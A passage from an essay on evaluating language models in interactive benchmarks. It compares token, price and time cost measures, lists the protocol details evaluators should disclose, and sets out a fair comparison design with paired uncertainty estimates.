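Elapsed time is the right axis for a user who is waiting, but using it gives models on fast servers an advantage. TerminalBench's median time limit is 15 minutes per task. Excluding time spent on tools, a model that generates 50 tokens per second can write 45,000 tokens in that time, and one that generates 150 can write 135,000. Independent attempts also have an advantage on this axis because they can all run at once.

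Tokens are a more stable measure than price or elapsed time for comparing protocols within one model, provided the evaluator states which tokens count. But the evaluator need not choose just one. If they log new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output tokens for every run, along with price and elapsed time, readers can plot the results against whichever measure matters to them.

### What an interactive benchmark should disclose

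The cost axis is only one part of the protocol. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue that evaluators should also describe the system under test, the rules of the interaction and the behaviour of whoever replies to the model. They recommend reporting action costs separately from success and checking whether conclusions hold with a different judge. Their position paper gives reasons for these disclosures but does not test their effect experimentally.

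Yue and colleagues' mathematics test already meets much of this standard:

| Item to disclose | What Yue and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Allowed actions | A question or a submission in each round |
| Who replies | Grok-4.1-fast, with the reference answer and four permitted replies to questions |
| Stopping rule | A correct submission or 20 rounds |
| Randomness | Temperature 0 for player and judge |
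| Cost, separate from success | Mean player tokens, without saying whether these include input or hidden reasoning |
| Results with other judges | Scores for three of the six players |

The largest omission is on the other side of the comparison, where they give the pass@k results only as a range across models.

Xuan and colleagues also distinguish claims about a model from claims about a complete system, which includes tools, memory, prompts and surrounding software. An evaluator comparing models should keep everything else fixed, while one comparing systems should test these parts along with the model and describe them in the report. The judge in the mathematics test doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the player depends on it but wouldn't normally come with one.

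Not every benchmark needs to become interactive. If a fixed question and a final answer provide all the evidence a claim needs, the simpler test takes less compute and is easier to reproduce.

### A specification for a fair comparison

A fair repeat of the mathematics experiment could use the following rules:

- Count all generated tokens, including hidden reasoning, as the main cost. Publish input, cached input and the judge's tokens separately.
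- Publish the token count of every run, with the median, the 90th percentile and the share of runs that reached the limit.
- Stop both protocols at the first correct submission, and also give the cost of a sampler that always completes its k attempts.
- Report interactive success on the first submission as well as after all permitted submissions.
- Publish the judge's prompt, the material it can see and all its replies. Have a mathematician check a sample of them, and include a condition in which the judge only marks submissions.
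- Test budgets of a quarter, half, one and two times the mean cost of the original interactive runs. Tell the player its limit, and use a temperature above zero.
- Choose the division into runs and steps before seeing the scores, or choose it on separate problems. Picking the best cell of a grid afterwards favours whichever cell was lucky.

The uncertainty estimate should use the fact that both protocols face the same problems. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts the estimated pass@k from the interactive success rate, then averages the differences. If d_i is the difference on problem i and s_d is the standard deviation of these differences over n problems, the standard error of the average is

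$$\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

In the earlier example, interaction solves 40 of the 52 problems, and sampling solves 32 of those 40 and no others. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 25. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems would widen the interval to between −2 and 33, which includes zero, so a clear difference would look uncertain.

Resampling only the runs isn't enough to show that a result generalises to new questions. On the 100 two-search questions, with 64 runs per question, Zhai and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning the model solved five questions it hadn't solved before and no longer solved one that it had. They computed intervals by redrawing runs while keeping the questions fixed, and concluded that the effect was not sampling noise. This supports a claim about those 100 questions, but six changes are very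 little evidence about new ones, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. An evaluator who wants to generalise should resample whole problems and keep each problem's results under both protocols together.

This design would require a manageable number of tokens. With 32 independent attempts per problem and five interactive runs at each of the four budgets, even Qwen3-max would need at most about 19 million tokens for all 52 problems, based on its published token counts. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 30 million tokens for a single run on SWE-Bench Pro, although their limit included input tokens.
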